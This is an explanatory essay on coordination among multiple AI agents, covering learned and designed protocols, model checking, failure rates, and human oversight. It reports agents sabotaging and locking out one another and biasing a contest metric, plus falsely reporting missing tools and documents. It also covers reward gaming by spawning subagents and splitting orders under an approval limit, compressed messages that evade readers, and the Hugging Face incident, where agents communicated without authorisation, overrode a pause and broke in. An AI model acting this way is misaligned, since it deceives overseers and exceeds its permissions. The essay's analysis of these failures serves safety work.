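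In Overcooked V2, where two cooks share a kitchen, agents trained with four earlier methods averaged no more than 112 points with unfamiliar partners in any of six kitchens. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged between 130 and 218 when paired with programs from separate runs. Programs written by different developers' models also worked together, and the best pairings were between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one version of the card game Yokai, Fable's programs averaged 6.9 and Astra's averaged 6.5, both above the 5.7 average for a small sample of human pairs.

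The models' memory of the kitchens from their training data is unlikely to explain most of the result. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, and the programs also did well in two new ones that the researchers designed.

The instructions mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked for programs that would score highest with a copy of themselves instead of with strangers, more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between the two scores. Better models can evidently avoid private conventions when asked to, but they are also better at exploiting them otherwise. A company that trains a team only on the team's own results is in effect asking for the highest score with familiar partners.

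Hanabi allowed a direct test of written conventions. Chirra and colleagues paired the programs with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players, and with bots trained on records of human games. Some of the coding agents received a written description of the conventions and others did not:

| Model | With the convention bot, no description | With the convention bot, description | With human-trained bots, no description | With human-trained bots, description |
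|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

The description helped every model when it was paired with the partner that used those conventions. With the other bots, two models did slightly better and two slightly worse. The models already knew most of the conventions, earning 83% to 89% of the points when asked to recall them. So the description probably helped partly by telling them which conventions to use, though it also included worked examples.

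Some of the best evidence for the mixed position is that a hybrid got the highest scores with both kinds of bot. The hybrid was a neural network that learned through billions of steps of self-play, with an added reward during training for choosing the moves of a convention-following program. People had written the conventions, and a language model had turned them into code. The version based on Astra's program scored 21.97 with the convention bot, which scores only 21.05 with a copy of itself.

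### Conventions from shared training data

Language models from different companies have read much of the same text, so they may already share enough conventions to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. People often coordinate without talking by choosing the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Two people who must name the same number from 1 to 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100.

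In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models tacit coordination questions and compared their answers with those of human groups in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched or beat the humans. They were competitive on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the best answer depended more on culture. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to the human level or above. More reasoning didn't help, and one model sometimes reasoned at length and then picked the first option on a randomly ordered list.

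Shared habits can also lead agents to different choices. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* describes a version of the lever game in which one lever has a payoff of 1.01 and another has a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Either choice would work if everyone made it. Alphabetical order, which the models also often use, fails when agents read the same task in different languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

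### When agents are too similar

Similar habits help when agents need to make the same choice, but most teams also need them to make different ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tend to do well in games where they should match and badly in games where they should differ, since nothing determines which copy should make which choice. Thinking harder about the partner may not help, because, as *Theory of Scene* (2026) points out, an agent predicting a copy of itself just reproduces its own uncertainty.

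Suppose 20 agents each choose one of 20 companies to research, without communicating. If they all reason identically and start with the most famous company, they cover only that one. If each chooses at random, they cover about $20\,(1 - 0.95^{20}) \approx 12.8$ companies on average. If they follow a rule that agent 1 takes company 1, agent 2 takes company 2 and so on, they cover all 20.

In an early version of the game-building task in Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, 30 agents came online together, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) called "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent may gain by sending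 requests more often if the others don't, but when they all do it, none of them gains and the system clogs up.

The number comes from a single run, and agents with different instructions and histories would probably behave less alike. The problem isn't limited to Claude. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tested language-model agents competing for a limited shared resource and found that they coordinated no better than humans or simple baselines. Older work on such games suggests that a group uses a resource more efficiently when its members behave differently from one another, however clever each one is.

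### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Lever games assume that both players want the same thing, but agents with different owners often don't. Anthropic tested this by giving three copies of a model the same job on the same server, which was to rewrite a program in another language. Each copy's instructions named a different language, and none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran this for four hours at a time, 120 times per model, and sorted the endings into four kinds:

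- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Withdrawal:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to stop.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Agents sabotaged each other's work and disguised their own. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended in force or without a settlement. In most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, the agents settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of all runs ended in a truce.

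That figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs, an agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access and made peace. Truces also didn't necessarily serve the users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for a measure that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. Still, the difference between Mythos 5 and the older models is very large, which shows that improvised coordination can improve a lot from one model generation to the next, even in a dispute.

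More capable models can also lock others out faster, so Anthropic doesn't conclude that they are always more cooperative. The three agents fought even though they were copies of one model, with the same training and habits.

### What a rule for claiming work would have changed

In one simple protocol, an agent registers a claim to a task on a shared list before starting it. Software outside the agents' control accepts the first claim and rejects any other, and a claim expires if its holder stops reporting progress. This combines the Contract Net's rule of one contractor per task with a social law against interfering with another agent's work.

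With such a list, the 18 agents would have discovered their duplicate branches immediately. Even very similar agents would then split up. If 20 identical agents all tried the 20 companies in the same order, they would make 20 claims for the first company, 19 for the second and so on, or 210 in total. That is a little wasteful, but every company would end up with one agent.

For the crowded queue, the equivalent rule is one open request per agent, with a notice when a slot becomes free. Some jobs would still have had to wait, because the rule couldn't have added capacity, but agents would have had no reason to ask 30 times a second and no way to do it. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such rules themselves. That might work with cooperative agents, but an agent that ignores the agreement gains an advantage unless software enforces it.

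The three-way conflict is harder. With a claim in place, the second and third agents would have known at the start that someone else was already rewriting the program, and they could have asked their users what to do. But the claim would not have determined which language was right, and first come, first served would have favoured whichever agent started first. The agents also had enough control over the server to lock each other out, so they could have deleted a list of claims stored there. The protocol would have needed a person with authority over all three users, and permissions that the agents couldn't change.

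### What public standards settle

Companies already have two widely used standards for connecting agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems. MCP standardizes how an agent uses a tool or data source. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 for passing work from one agent to another. That June, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

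| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Connecting agents to tools and data | Passing tasks between agents |
| Current version | 2026-07-28 | 1.0.1, with 1.1 close to release |
| Host | Agentic AI Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation, since August 2026 |

The foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, so no single company controls either standard. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 member organizations in October. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organizations back A2A, including large cloud providers that have built it into their products. But Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it.

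Suppose the lead agent on the company report needs a list of lawsuits from another firm's legal agent. Under A2A, it downloads that agent's card from a standard web address, reads which skills the agent offers, logs in by a method listed on the card and sends its request. The legal agent opens a numbered task. If the request is unclear, it can set the task to "input required" and ask whether to include subsidiaries. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The lead agent can sign up for a notice instead of checking repeatedly, which would help with crowded queues if agents chose to do it.

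Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* stresses that the standard treats the other agent as opaque. The lead agent doesn't learn which model the legal agent runs, what it remembers or how it plans the work. This protects trade secrets and lets each company change its own system freely. It also means that the lead agent learns from a "completed" status only that the legal agent considers the job done. If the legal agent counts only open lawsuits and the client wanted settled ones too, the report will be wrong even if every message is valid.

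Other gaps are more practical. According to Rijo, A2A has no standard interface for a registry where agents could look each other up. MCP's authorization assumes that a person approves access in a browser. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) say they have not finished a standard way to recognize agents that act for an absent user or pass limited authority to subagents. They are also still working on messages for long jobs that someone may need to redirect partway through.

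Agents can share a message format without sharing intentions. Cohen and Levesque's theory of teamwork would require an agent to tell its partner that a goal has become pointless, but A2A doesn't. The three agents on the server didn't lack a message format either, since some eventually settled their conflict by leaving each other notes in ordinary files.

Davidson and colleagues go further and argue that open settings can't depend on fixed protocols, because nobody can write one for every situation or force independent companies to follow it. A2A avoids the first problem as the Contract Net does, by fixing only the form of the messages. No one can control how another company's agent makes decisions, but the owner of a server or queue can enforce rules by refusing requests that break them. Protocols for agents that have never met are therefore most useful where somebody owns a resource the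 agents share.

### Pairing agents from different developers

Researchers could test this by pairing each agent with a copy of itself, an agent it trained with, and an agent from another developer. Each pair would work without a protocol, with a page of shared principles, and with a protocol that software enforces. Some tasks should require the agents to make the same choice, some should require them to divide the work, and some should give them conflicting instructions.

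The most useful measure would be the share of its usual score that an agent keeps when it plays with a partner it has never met. In Hanabi, agents trained by ordinary self-play kept about 11%, and those trained with the best version of Other-Play kept 92%. In the version of Yokai where people averaged 5.7, Fable's programs kept 97%. Chirra and colleagues have already done part of this experiment, but only in games where all players share one score and no protocol is enforced.

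If jointly trained agents kept most of their score when paired with agents they had never met, the main objection to learned coordination between companies would disappear. If they needed a page of shared principles to do so, developers would still have to agree on very little. If unfamiliar agents worked well together until their instructions conflicted, companies could leave ordinary cooperation to the agents and concentrate on rules for disputes, such as who may claim a task and which person decides when two users want different things.

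## Can the behaviour of the whole be predicted?

Even a company that runs every agent itself will want to know in advance what the group will do. Such a system can be predictable in at least three senses. People may know which steps can occur, for example that two agents will never hold the same task. They may know how often the result is right, such as 90 reports in 100. Or they may know what will happen in untested conditions, such as after a model update or with 200 companies instead of 20.

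A system can be predictable in one respect and not in another. If a team of agents always gets 60% of its reports right, its success rate is predictable, but nobody can tell in advance which reports will be wrong. The case for designed coordination is strongest on predicting which steps the agents can take, and the case for learned coordination is strongest on predicting how often they will succeed. With either approach, it is hard to predict what the agents will do in untested conditions.

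### A task that only one agent can hold

An engineer can write the rule for claiming work as a state machine, which lists the situations a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Here is one for a single company profile and two research agents, A and B:

| State | What can happen | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A claims the task | Held by A |
| Open | B claims the task | Held by B |
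| Held by A or B | The holder returns a result | Under review |
| Held by A or B | The holder gives the task back, or its deadline passes | Open |
| Under review | The reviewer accepts the result | Done |
| Under review | The reviewer rejects the result | Open |

A model checker is a program that starts in the first state, follows every possible event and records every state it reaches. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes its job as deciding whether a formal model of the system satisfies a specification. Here the specification has two conditions, which must hold for every reachable state $s$:

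$$|H(s)| \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s \ne \text{Done} \;\Rightarrow\; s \text{ has a next state}$$

$H(s)$ is the set of agents that hold the task. The left condition rules out two agents holding the task, and the right one rules out deadlock, where work remains but nothing further can happen. The checker reaches five states. None has two holders, and every state except Done has a transition to another state, so the protocol passes.

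That was easy because the software accepts or rejects a claim in one step. Suppose instead that an agent first looks at the list and then writes its name. A sees that the task is open, B sees the same, A writes its name and starts work, and then B does too. A checker would find this four-step sequence and show it to the engineer. Ordinary testing could easily miss it, because it happens only if B looks in the short interval between A's two steps.

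Forgetting the deadline causes a different fault, in which a crashed agent holds the task forever. The checker finds this fault if the model of the system includes crashes.

A reviewer may accept or reject a result, and the checker follows both branches, so it doesn't have to predict what a language model will decide. The guarantee therefore still holds if the model changes, provided that ordinary software enforces the rules.

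But passing the check doesn't guarantee that the job will finish. The reviewer could reject every result, and the task would repeat indefinitely without reaching a deadlock. A cap on rejections, after which a person decides, would end that loop.

Larger systems also have many more states. With ten agents, one task has 13 states, and 20 tasks have up to $13^{20}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$. Under these rules the tasks don't affect each other, so checking one is enough. If each agent could hold only one task at a time, the tasks would interact, and the engineer might have to check a smaller version of the system.

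### From a checked plan to a running team

Language models can now write such protocols. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write protocols for 48 tasks and repair them whenever a model checker found a fault. Thirty passed on the first attempt, and the rest after at most four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, yet no check took more than a minute.

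The researchers then had agents running a small model, GPT-5 mini, carry out the tasks in four ways:

| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked protocol in the prompts, with software rejecting undeclared messages and locks | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Checked protocol in the prompts only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
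| Software manages every message and lock | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A chat room with no protocol | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

Even the best arrangement got stuck in 8.8% of runs, although the checker had ruled out deadlock. The software checked that the protocol allowed each message, but not that agents sent messages in the right order, and some agents departed from the order in their prompts. The strictest arrangement made the steps more predictable and got stuck least often, but it was less likely to succeed, leaving many jobs incomplete because it could not adapt when a tool failed.

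Xia and colleagues compared checked and unchecked protocols on 15 tasks, using the same software for both. Checking itself reduced the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%.

A designer can also avoid the search for faults. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language in which someone writes one chart of who sends what to whom, and software derives each agent's part from it. Any chart that passes a basic validity test, including one that a language model writes during the job, is free of deadlock. The proof doesn't yet cover cases where a call to a model never returns.

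Without a coordination rule, the risk of deadlock depends heavily on the model. *DPBench* (2026) tested groups of five agents that needed shared resources at the same moment and could not communicate. They deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A textbook rule, under which every agent picks up resources in the same fixed order, prevents deadlock with any model that follows it. Three rounds of discussion beforehand also reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate from 90% to zero, but that result comes from one model in one setting.

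### A valid message can be false

In the state machine above, a research agent can return "no lawsuits" without opening any court files. If the reviewer accepts that result, the profile can be wrong even though every step followed the protocol.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organization. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. Other agents tended to accept such reports and stop trying. Some lead agents wrote that documents were "not provided" when they had never contacted the colleague who had them.

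Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a group is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol carries out the check. A designer can apply this by requiring the reviewer to open the court register before a task moves from "under review" to "done". Software can confirm that the reviewer opened the register, but not that the reviewer understood it.

One kind of check won't catch every problem. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that tests of each subtask's output can miss an agent working from out-of-date information, and that a detector for this doesn't assess the output.

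### Ten steps at 95%

How often the whole job succeeds depends on how errors accumulate. Suppose the company report takes ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the report. If the errors are independent, the team succeeds with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If a checker catches and repairs a share $c$ of the errors, this becomes

$$\big(1 - 0.05\,(1-c)\big)^{10}$$

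Suppose a report takes ten steps, and a worker agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right. The whole report is then correct about 60% of the time. A checker that repairs 80% of errors raises each step to 99% and the whole report to about 90%. If the checker misses many of the same errors as the worker and repairs only 20%, each step reaches 96% and the report about 66%. Adding a checker can therefore remove about three quarters of the failures or only about a sixth, and the workflow diagram looks the same in both cases.

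When a copy of the same model reviews an agent's work, the two are likely to share blind spots. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this danger "monoculture collapse". Agents built on one model can fail on the same input, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

The formula also holds only if the checker never spoils correct work and errors are spread evenly across reports. Suppose half of all reports are easy and have no errors, while in the other half each step is right 90% of the time. The average step is still right 95% of the time, but about 67% of reports come out right instead of 60%. Someone who has measured only the steps can't calculate the success rate of the whole and has to run complete jobs to find it.

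### How designed teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined complete jobs. They collected 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven popular frameworks. Six expert annotators helped develop a list of fourteen kinds of failure from a smaller sample, and a language model then applied the list to the full collection. These are the shares of all the failures it labelled:

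| Group | Kind of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a step | 15.7% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task instructions | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier conversation | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
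| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | under 1% |
| Checking (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their test tasks. Each had its own tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and the models are now old. Later papers sometimes wrongly quote the range as a failure rate in production.

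People had designed most of these systems. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company, with fixed roles and phases. So specifying a team's organization has not been enough to make the team reliable. Redesigning ChatDev's structure raised its success rate on one set of programming tasks from 25% to about 41%, but it still failed most of them.

But much of the design was in prompts, which agents can ignore. More than a third of the failures in the table involve repeating a step, restarting, or stopping at the wrong time. A state machine enforced by software could prevent many of those, but it would do little to stop an agent from misreading its instructions or approving a wrong answer.

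Newer models still have trouble with checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to its own agents and found incorrect checking in 66% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 14% of successful ones. For two other models, the gaps were 40 and 44 percentage points. The comparison is partly circular, because a run that ends with a wrong answer has usually passed a check that should have caught the error.

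If particular designs led to particular failures, a designer could anticipate them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this by writing down their predictions first. They organized Claude Opus 4.6 in five ways and had each team estimate the probability of 100 events from the betting site Polymarket. They split each team's error into parts with a standard formula:

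$$B = \text{UNC} + \text{REL} - \text{RES}$$

$B$ is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and UNC measures how uncertain the events were. REL is calibration error, which is high if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen much more or less often than 70% of the time. RES measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't.

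| Design | Prediction | REL (lower is better) | RES (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers, averaged | Moderate REL, high RES | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| Debate | REL improves, RES gets worse | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | Low REL, moderate RES | 0.025 | 0.112 |
| Pipeline | Both depend on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Discussion until agreement | Very low REL around the agreed value, very low RES | 0.026 | 0.094 |

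Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three predictions as upheld, which seems generous. They describe the debate prediction as only partly upheld, and the teams required to agree had the worst calibration. The prediction about pipelines could hardly have failed.

The better-supported part is that the two designs that push agents towards agreement had the lowest RES. On one question about the oil price, the debating team put the probability at 12% and the team that had to agree put it at 15%. The averaged, orchestrator and pipeline teams put it between 55% and 85%, and the event happened. However, no two designs differed significantly in overall score, and the researchers estimate that they would need about 500 questions to confirm even the largest differences. Designers can make sensible guesses about how a team will fail, but they cannot yet predict it reliably.

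### Why learned coordination is hard to forecast

Learned coordination fits the conditions in which it was learned, and it can be hard to tell how well it will work in others. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) tested this with two methods that use practice questions to adjust a team's structure without changing the models. The methods were AFlow's search and AgentDropout, which starts with every agent connected and removes links. Jang and Kim fitted each team to one of six kinds of question, then tested it on all six.

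An AgentDropout team fitted to true-or-false questions got 72.5% of them right, but only 0.6% of legal questions and 0.1% of science questions, because it couldn't handle questions that needed any other form of answer. A team fitted to legal questions averaged 55.8% on the other five kinds, close to the 56.3% average of teams fitted to each kind. The teams' scores on familiar questions didn't predict how well they would do on the others. Fitting a team to a mixture of all six kinds avoided the first team's failure, which helps if the developer can predict the mixture of questions the team will face.

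A team can also score well when its division of labour has broken down. On science questions, the legal team did slightly better than the team fitted to science, but a measure of how well its agents kept to distinct roles fell to 22% of its usual level. The agents were apparently good enough to answer without working as a team. The same breakdown might ruin the result on a task that needed the division of labour.

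Repeating the training can also produce a different system. The Hanabi agents trained by ordinary self-play, for example, did very well with their own partners but failed with agents from other training runs, because each run had produced different conventions. If a company retrains its team of agents, the new team may get the same average score but behave differently, in which case tests of the old team's behaviour no longer apply.

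Agents can also game their rewards, as when an orchestrator starts useless subagents to collect a bonus. A test that uses the same score as the training will count this as success. Written limits don't necessarily help. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that has to keep goods in stock but needs approval for orders above $10,000. The agent avoids needing approval, without breaking the rule, by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999.

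Agents with no team training can be just as surprising. In *DPBench*, doubling a group from five agents to ten cut its deadlock rate from 90% to 10%. Most people would probably have expected the larger group to deadlock more often.

### The case for measuring

Defenders of training can answer that nobody needs to understand a policy to know how often it works. A developer can freeze it and run it thousands of times. If a failure with probability $p$ never appears in $n$ independent runs, then with 95% confidence

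$$p < \frac{3}{n} \quad\text{(approximately)}$$

After 3,000 runs without a leaked file, a developer can be fairly sure that leaks happen in fewer than one run in 1,000 under the same conditions.

Hand-built systems often get much less testing. An engineer may respond to a client's complaint by adding a sentence to a prompt, trying it on two reports and releasing it. Reid and colleagues warn that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent to test. By that standard, nobody has measured the current versions of many hand-built teams in daily use.

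This is a fair complaint about how people work, but it isn't an argument against design. An engineer can run a hand-built team 3,000 times too, and Cadet and colleagues' puzzle tests show how few resources that can take. Measurements of a trained team also go out of date when the developer retrains it or a supplier changes one of its tools. When software enforces a protocol, at least the guarantee about who can hold a task remains valid after such changes.

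Measuring a system's behaviour also requires recognizing its failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that AI judges given the same outputs disagreed about what had gone wrong. Three thousand runs are of little use if the judge misses the errors that matter, so people have to check a sample of its verdicts.

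### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues, at Australia's Gradient Institute, set out in 2025 how an organization could analyse the risks of a team when it controls all the agents. They begin with six ways such teams fail. Besides monoculture collapse, these are errors that cascade from one agent to the next, misunderstood messages, agents conforming to each other's mistakes, agents misjudging what others know, and agents whose separate goals conflict. An organization works out which of these its own team is most exposed to, then tests in four stages:

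1. **Simulation:** The agents work in an artificial setting, such as a set of invented companies with known lawsuits.
2. **Sandbox:** They face realistic conditions but can't affect anything outside.
3. **Pilot:** They do a limited amount of real work under close supervision.
4. **Full deployment:** People monitor for known failures and keep ways of discovering new ones.

Each stage risks more harm than the one before it. If the results of two stages conflict, the organization should find out why before continuing.

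Testers can also cause trouble on purpose by withholding a document, breaking a tool or adding a faulty agent. If a false revenue figure then passes through the whole team into the report, the testers learn that this can happen, but not how often it will happen in ordinary work, because they created the conditions themselves.

Rare failures are especially easy to miss. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100 tests, but a company that produces 10,000 reports should expect about ten. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. With a factor of 5, a rate of 1% becomes 5%. If testers saw no failures, they should multiply the upper limit of $3/n$ instead, because five times zero is still zero. After 300 clean runs, that limit is 1%, which the safety factor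 raises to 5%. The choice of factor is a judgement that nobody can confirm until the system is in use.

A pilot is more realistic, but the people supervising it may catch mistakes that would go unnoticed later. Staged testing is therefore good at finding faults while they are still easy to fix. Its success rate applies to conditions like those of the tests, which can change when the team gets a new model or a new kind of client.

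### Forecasts written down beforehand

Xia's and So's experiments involve different systems and tasks, so they can't settle whether designed or learned coordination is easier to predict. A direct test would compare a hand-designed team, a trained team, and a trained team inside a checked protocol, all with the same models and budget. Engineers would get the same number of practice runs with each, then forecast each team's success rate and most common failures after a specific change, such as a new model, twice as many agents, a broken tool or an unfamiliar kind of report. The researchers would then make the change, run the teams and score the forecasts.

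They would have to repeat the training perhaps ten times from different random starts, because a single team could behave well by luck. They should also report forecast error separately from the success rate. A client who needs reports for a court might budget for checking and choose a team that reliably gets 80% right over one that averages 88% but sometimes drops to 40% after an update.

Companies could collect some of this evidence without a special experiment. They already replace the models in their agent teams every few months, and each time they could publish a forecast before the switch and the result afterwards.

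## Can people read, stop and answer for what the agents do?

When a forecast turns out wrong, someone has to notice, stop the agents and put things right. Suppose the company report accuses the wrong firm of fraud. The client will want to know which agent wrote the accusation, what it had read and who should have checked it. A person should also be able to stop the agents before they send the report to anyone else.

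### What a protocol gives a supervisor

With a protocol, approved messages pass through channels that engineers built, so a supervisor knows where to look and ordinary software can keep a copy of each one. Message types, such as an award in the Contract Net, have fixed meanings. Engineers can also make the software wait for a person's approval before certain steps, such as opening confidential court files. Every task has an owner, because each contractor reports to a manager and the first manager reports to whoever ordered the work.

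Twenty companies using the Contract Net can exchange 440 messages, and a supervisor who spent 30 seconds on each would need almost four hours to read them. Approving only the 20 awards and the final report, at two minutes each, takes 42 minutes, and the other messages remain available if something goes wrong. Stopping the work is also simple if software enforces the rule that cancelling a contract cancels every subcontract under it.

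A log doesn't require such a strict protocol. Agents in Google's Antigravity, for example, can coordinate in free text on a visible message board. But people then have to interpret each message, and they can't tell from a log or formal checking whether what it says is true.

### How agents develop a code of their own

Agents can also learn their own meanings for messages. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jakob Foerster and colleagues gave agents a communication channel without telling them what any message meant, and rewarded the team for completing its task. One task was a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time and can communicate only by leaving a light on or off. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited the room. The agents learned to use the light to communicate.

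A smaller case shows how reward creates a meaning. One agent knows whether a company has a lawsuit and sends a 1 or a 0, and another has to guess from that. Suppose the sender uses 1 for "lawsuit" and 0 for "no lawsuit" with probability $s$, and the reverse code otherwise. The receiver reads the message in the first way with probability $r$. They succeed with probability

$$sr + (1-s)(1-r)$$

If $s$ and $r$ both start at 0.6, the pair succeeds 52% of the time. Each agent can improve the result by using the slightly more common code more often, so training pushes both numbers towards 1. If both started at 0.4, training would push them towards 0, and 1 would come to mean "no lawsuit". Either code works perfectly for the agents, but a person who sees a 1 can't tell which code the agents learned.

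With only two messages, the person could soon work out what each one means by comparing the messages with lawsuits. That becomes much harder if there are thousands of messages and the meaning of each depends on earlier ones.

Language models start from human languages, so people can read their messages before team training begins. But training can reward them for writing less, as in *s3*, where a successful team got a higher reward if it used fewer tokens. If a teammate can learn as much from "DE reg 0" as from "I searched the German register and found no lawsuits", the team does better to send the shorter message, and there is no penalty if people can't understand it. Agents save the most tokens by shortening the messages they send most often, so routine reports could be among the first to become unreadable.

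Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that limiting tokens and turns in subagent training could make agents' messages harder for people to read. That is a reasonable prediction, but it isn't a measurement. Hugging Face's teams wrote fewer tokens per attempt after training, but that alone doesn't show that their messages became harder to read.

Some of the best evidence about messages outside a controlled experiment comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents communicated without permission. Researchers from two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, studied more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. Many of the messages ran English words and abbreviations together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that agents often seemed to understand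 messages immediately, even ones with too little context to make sense alone. The agents may have supplied the missing context themselves because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks.

*Glimpses of superintelligence* describes the messages as compressed but still readable, and conjectures that people may eventually be unable to understand messages written for other agents. The more immediate problem is volume. The agents produced 70,000 messages in about five days, and one person would need 194 hours to read them at ten seconds each. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

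### Training for collaboration

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that subagent training was an important reason the agents deferred to one another. One agent recognized that its next step was unauthorized and paused, but continued after another agent wrote "GO". An approval point doesn't work if agents accept approval from each other.

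OpenAI explains the unauthorized communication in a similar way. In training, models could use an official tool to work with other agents, and doing so was useful. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes this behaviour generalized to settings without the tool. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

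That rise is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because the same model had also learned to persist for a long time and to cheat on some tasks, and many of the agents in the incident had impossible tasks. OpenAI would need to compare the model with one that had the same training except for the collaboration. METR can't confirm the explanation because its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Anderson points out that Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, though that case seems to have been less serious. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but that is also unconfirmed.

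If it is right, agents trained to cooperate can also cooperate in settings where nobody wanted them to. On the company report, every agent that asks for help belongs to the team, so an agent that helps whoever asks will score well. That training would not teach it to refuse a request from outside the team.

The incident also counts against designs that assume agents are isolated without enforcing it. OpenAI had given the agents no approved way to communicate, so a log of the approved channels would have missed their messages. People therefore also have to watch what agents do and, where possible, the reasoning they write before acting. OpenAI had monitors that read this reasoning but hadn't switched them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

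An alert also has to reach someone who can stop the agents. One of OpenAI's teams noticed unauthorized messages in late May, but the leaders handling a related security problem in July didn't know how significant they were. According to CyberScoop's news report *OpenAI*, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the run continued. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

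### Fixing prices with and without messages

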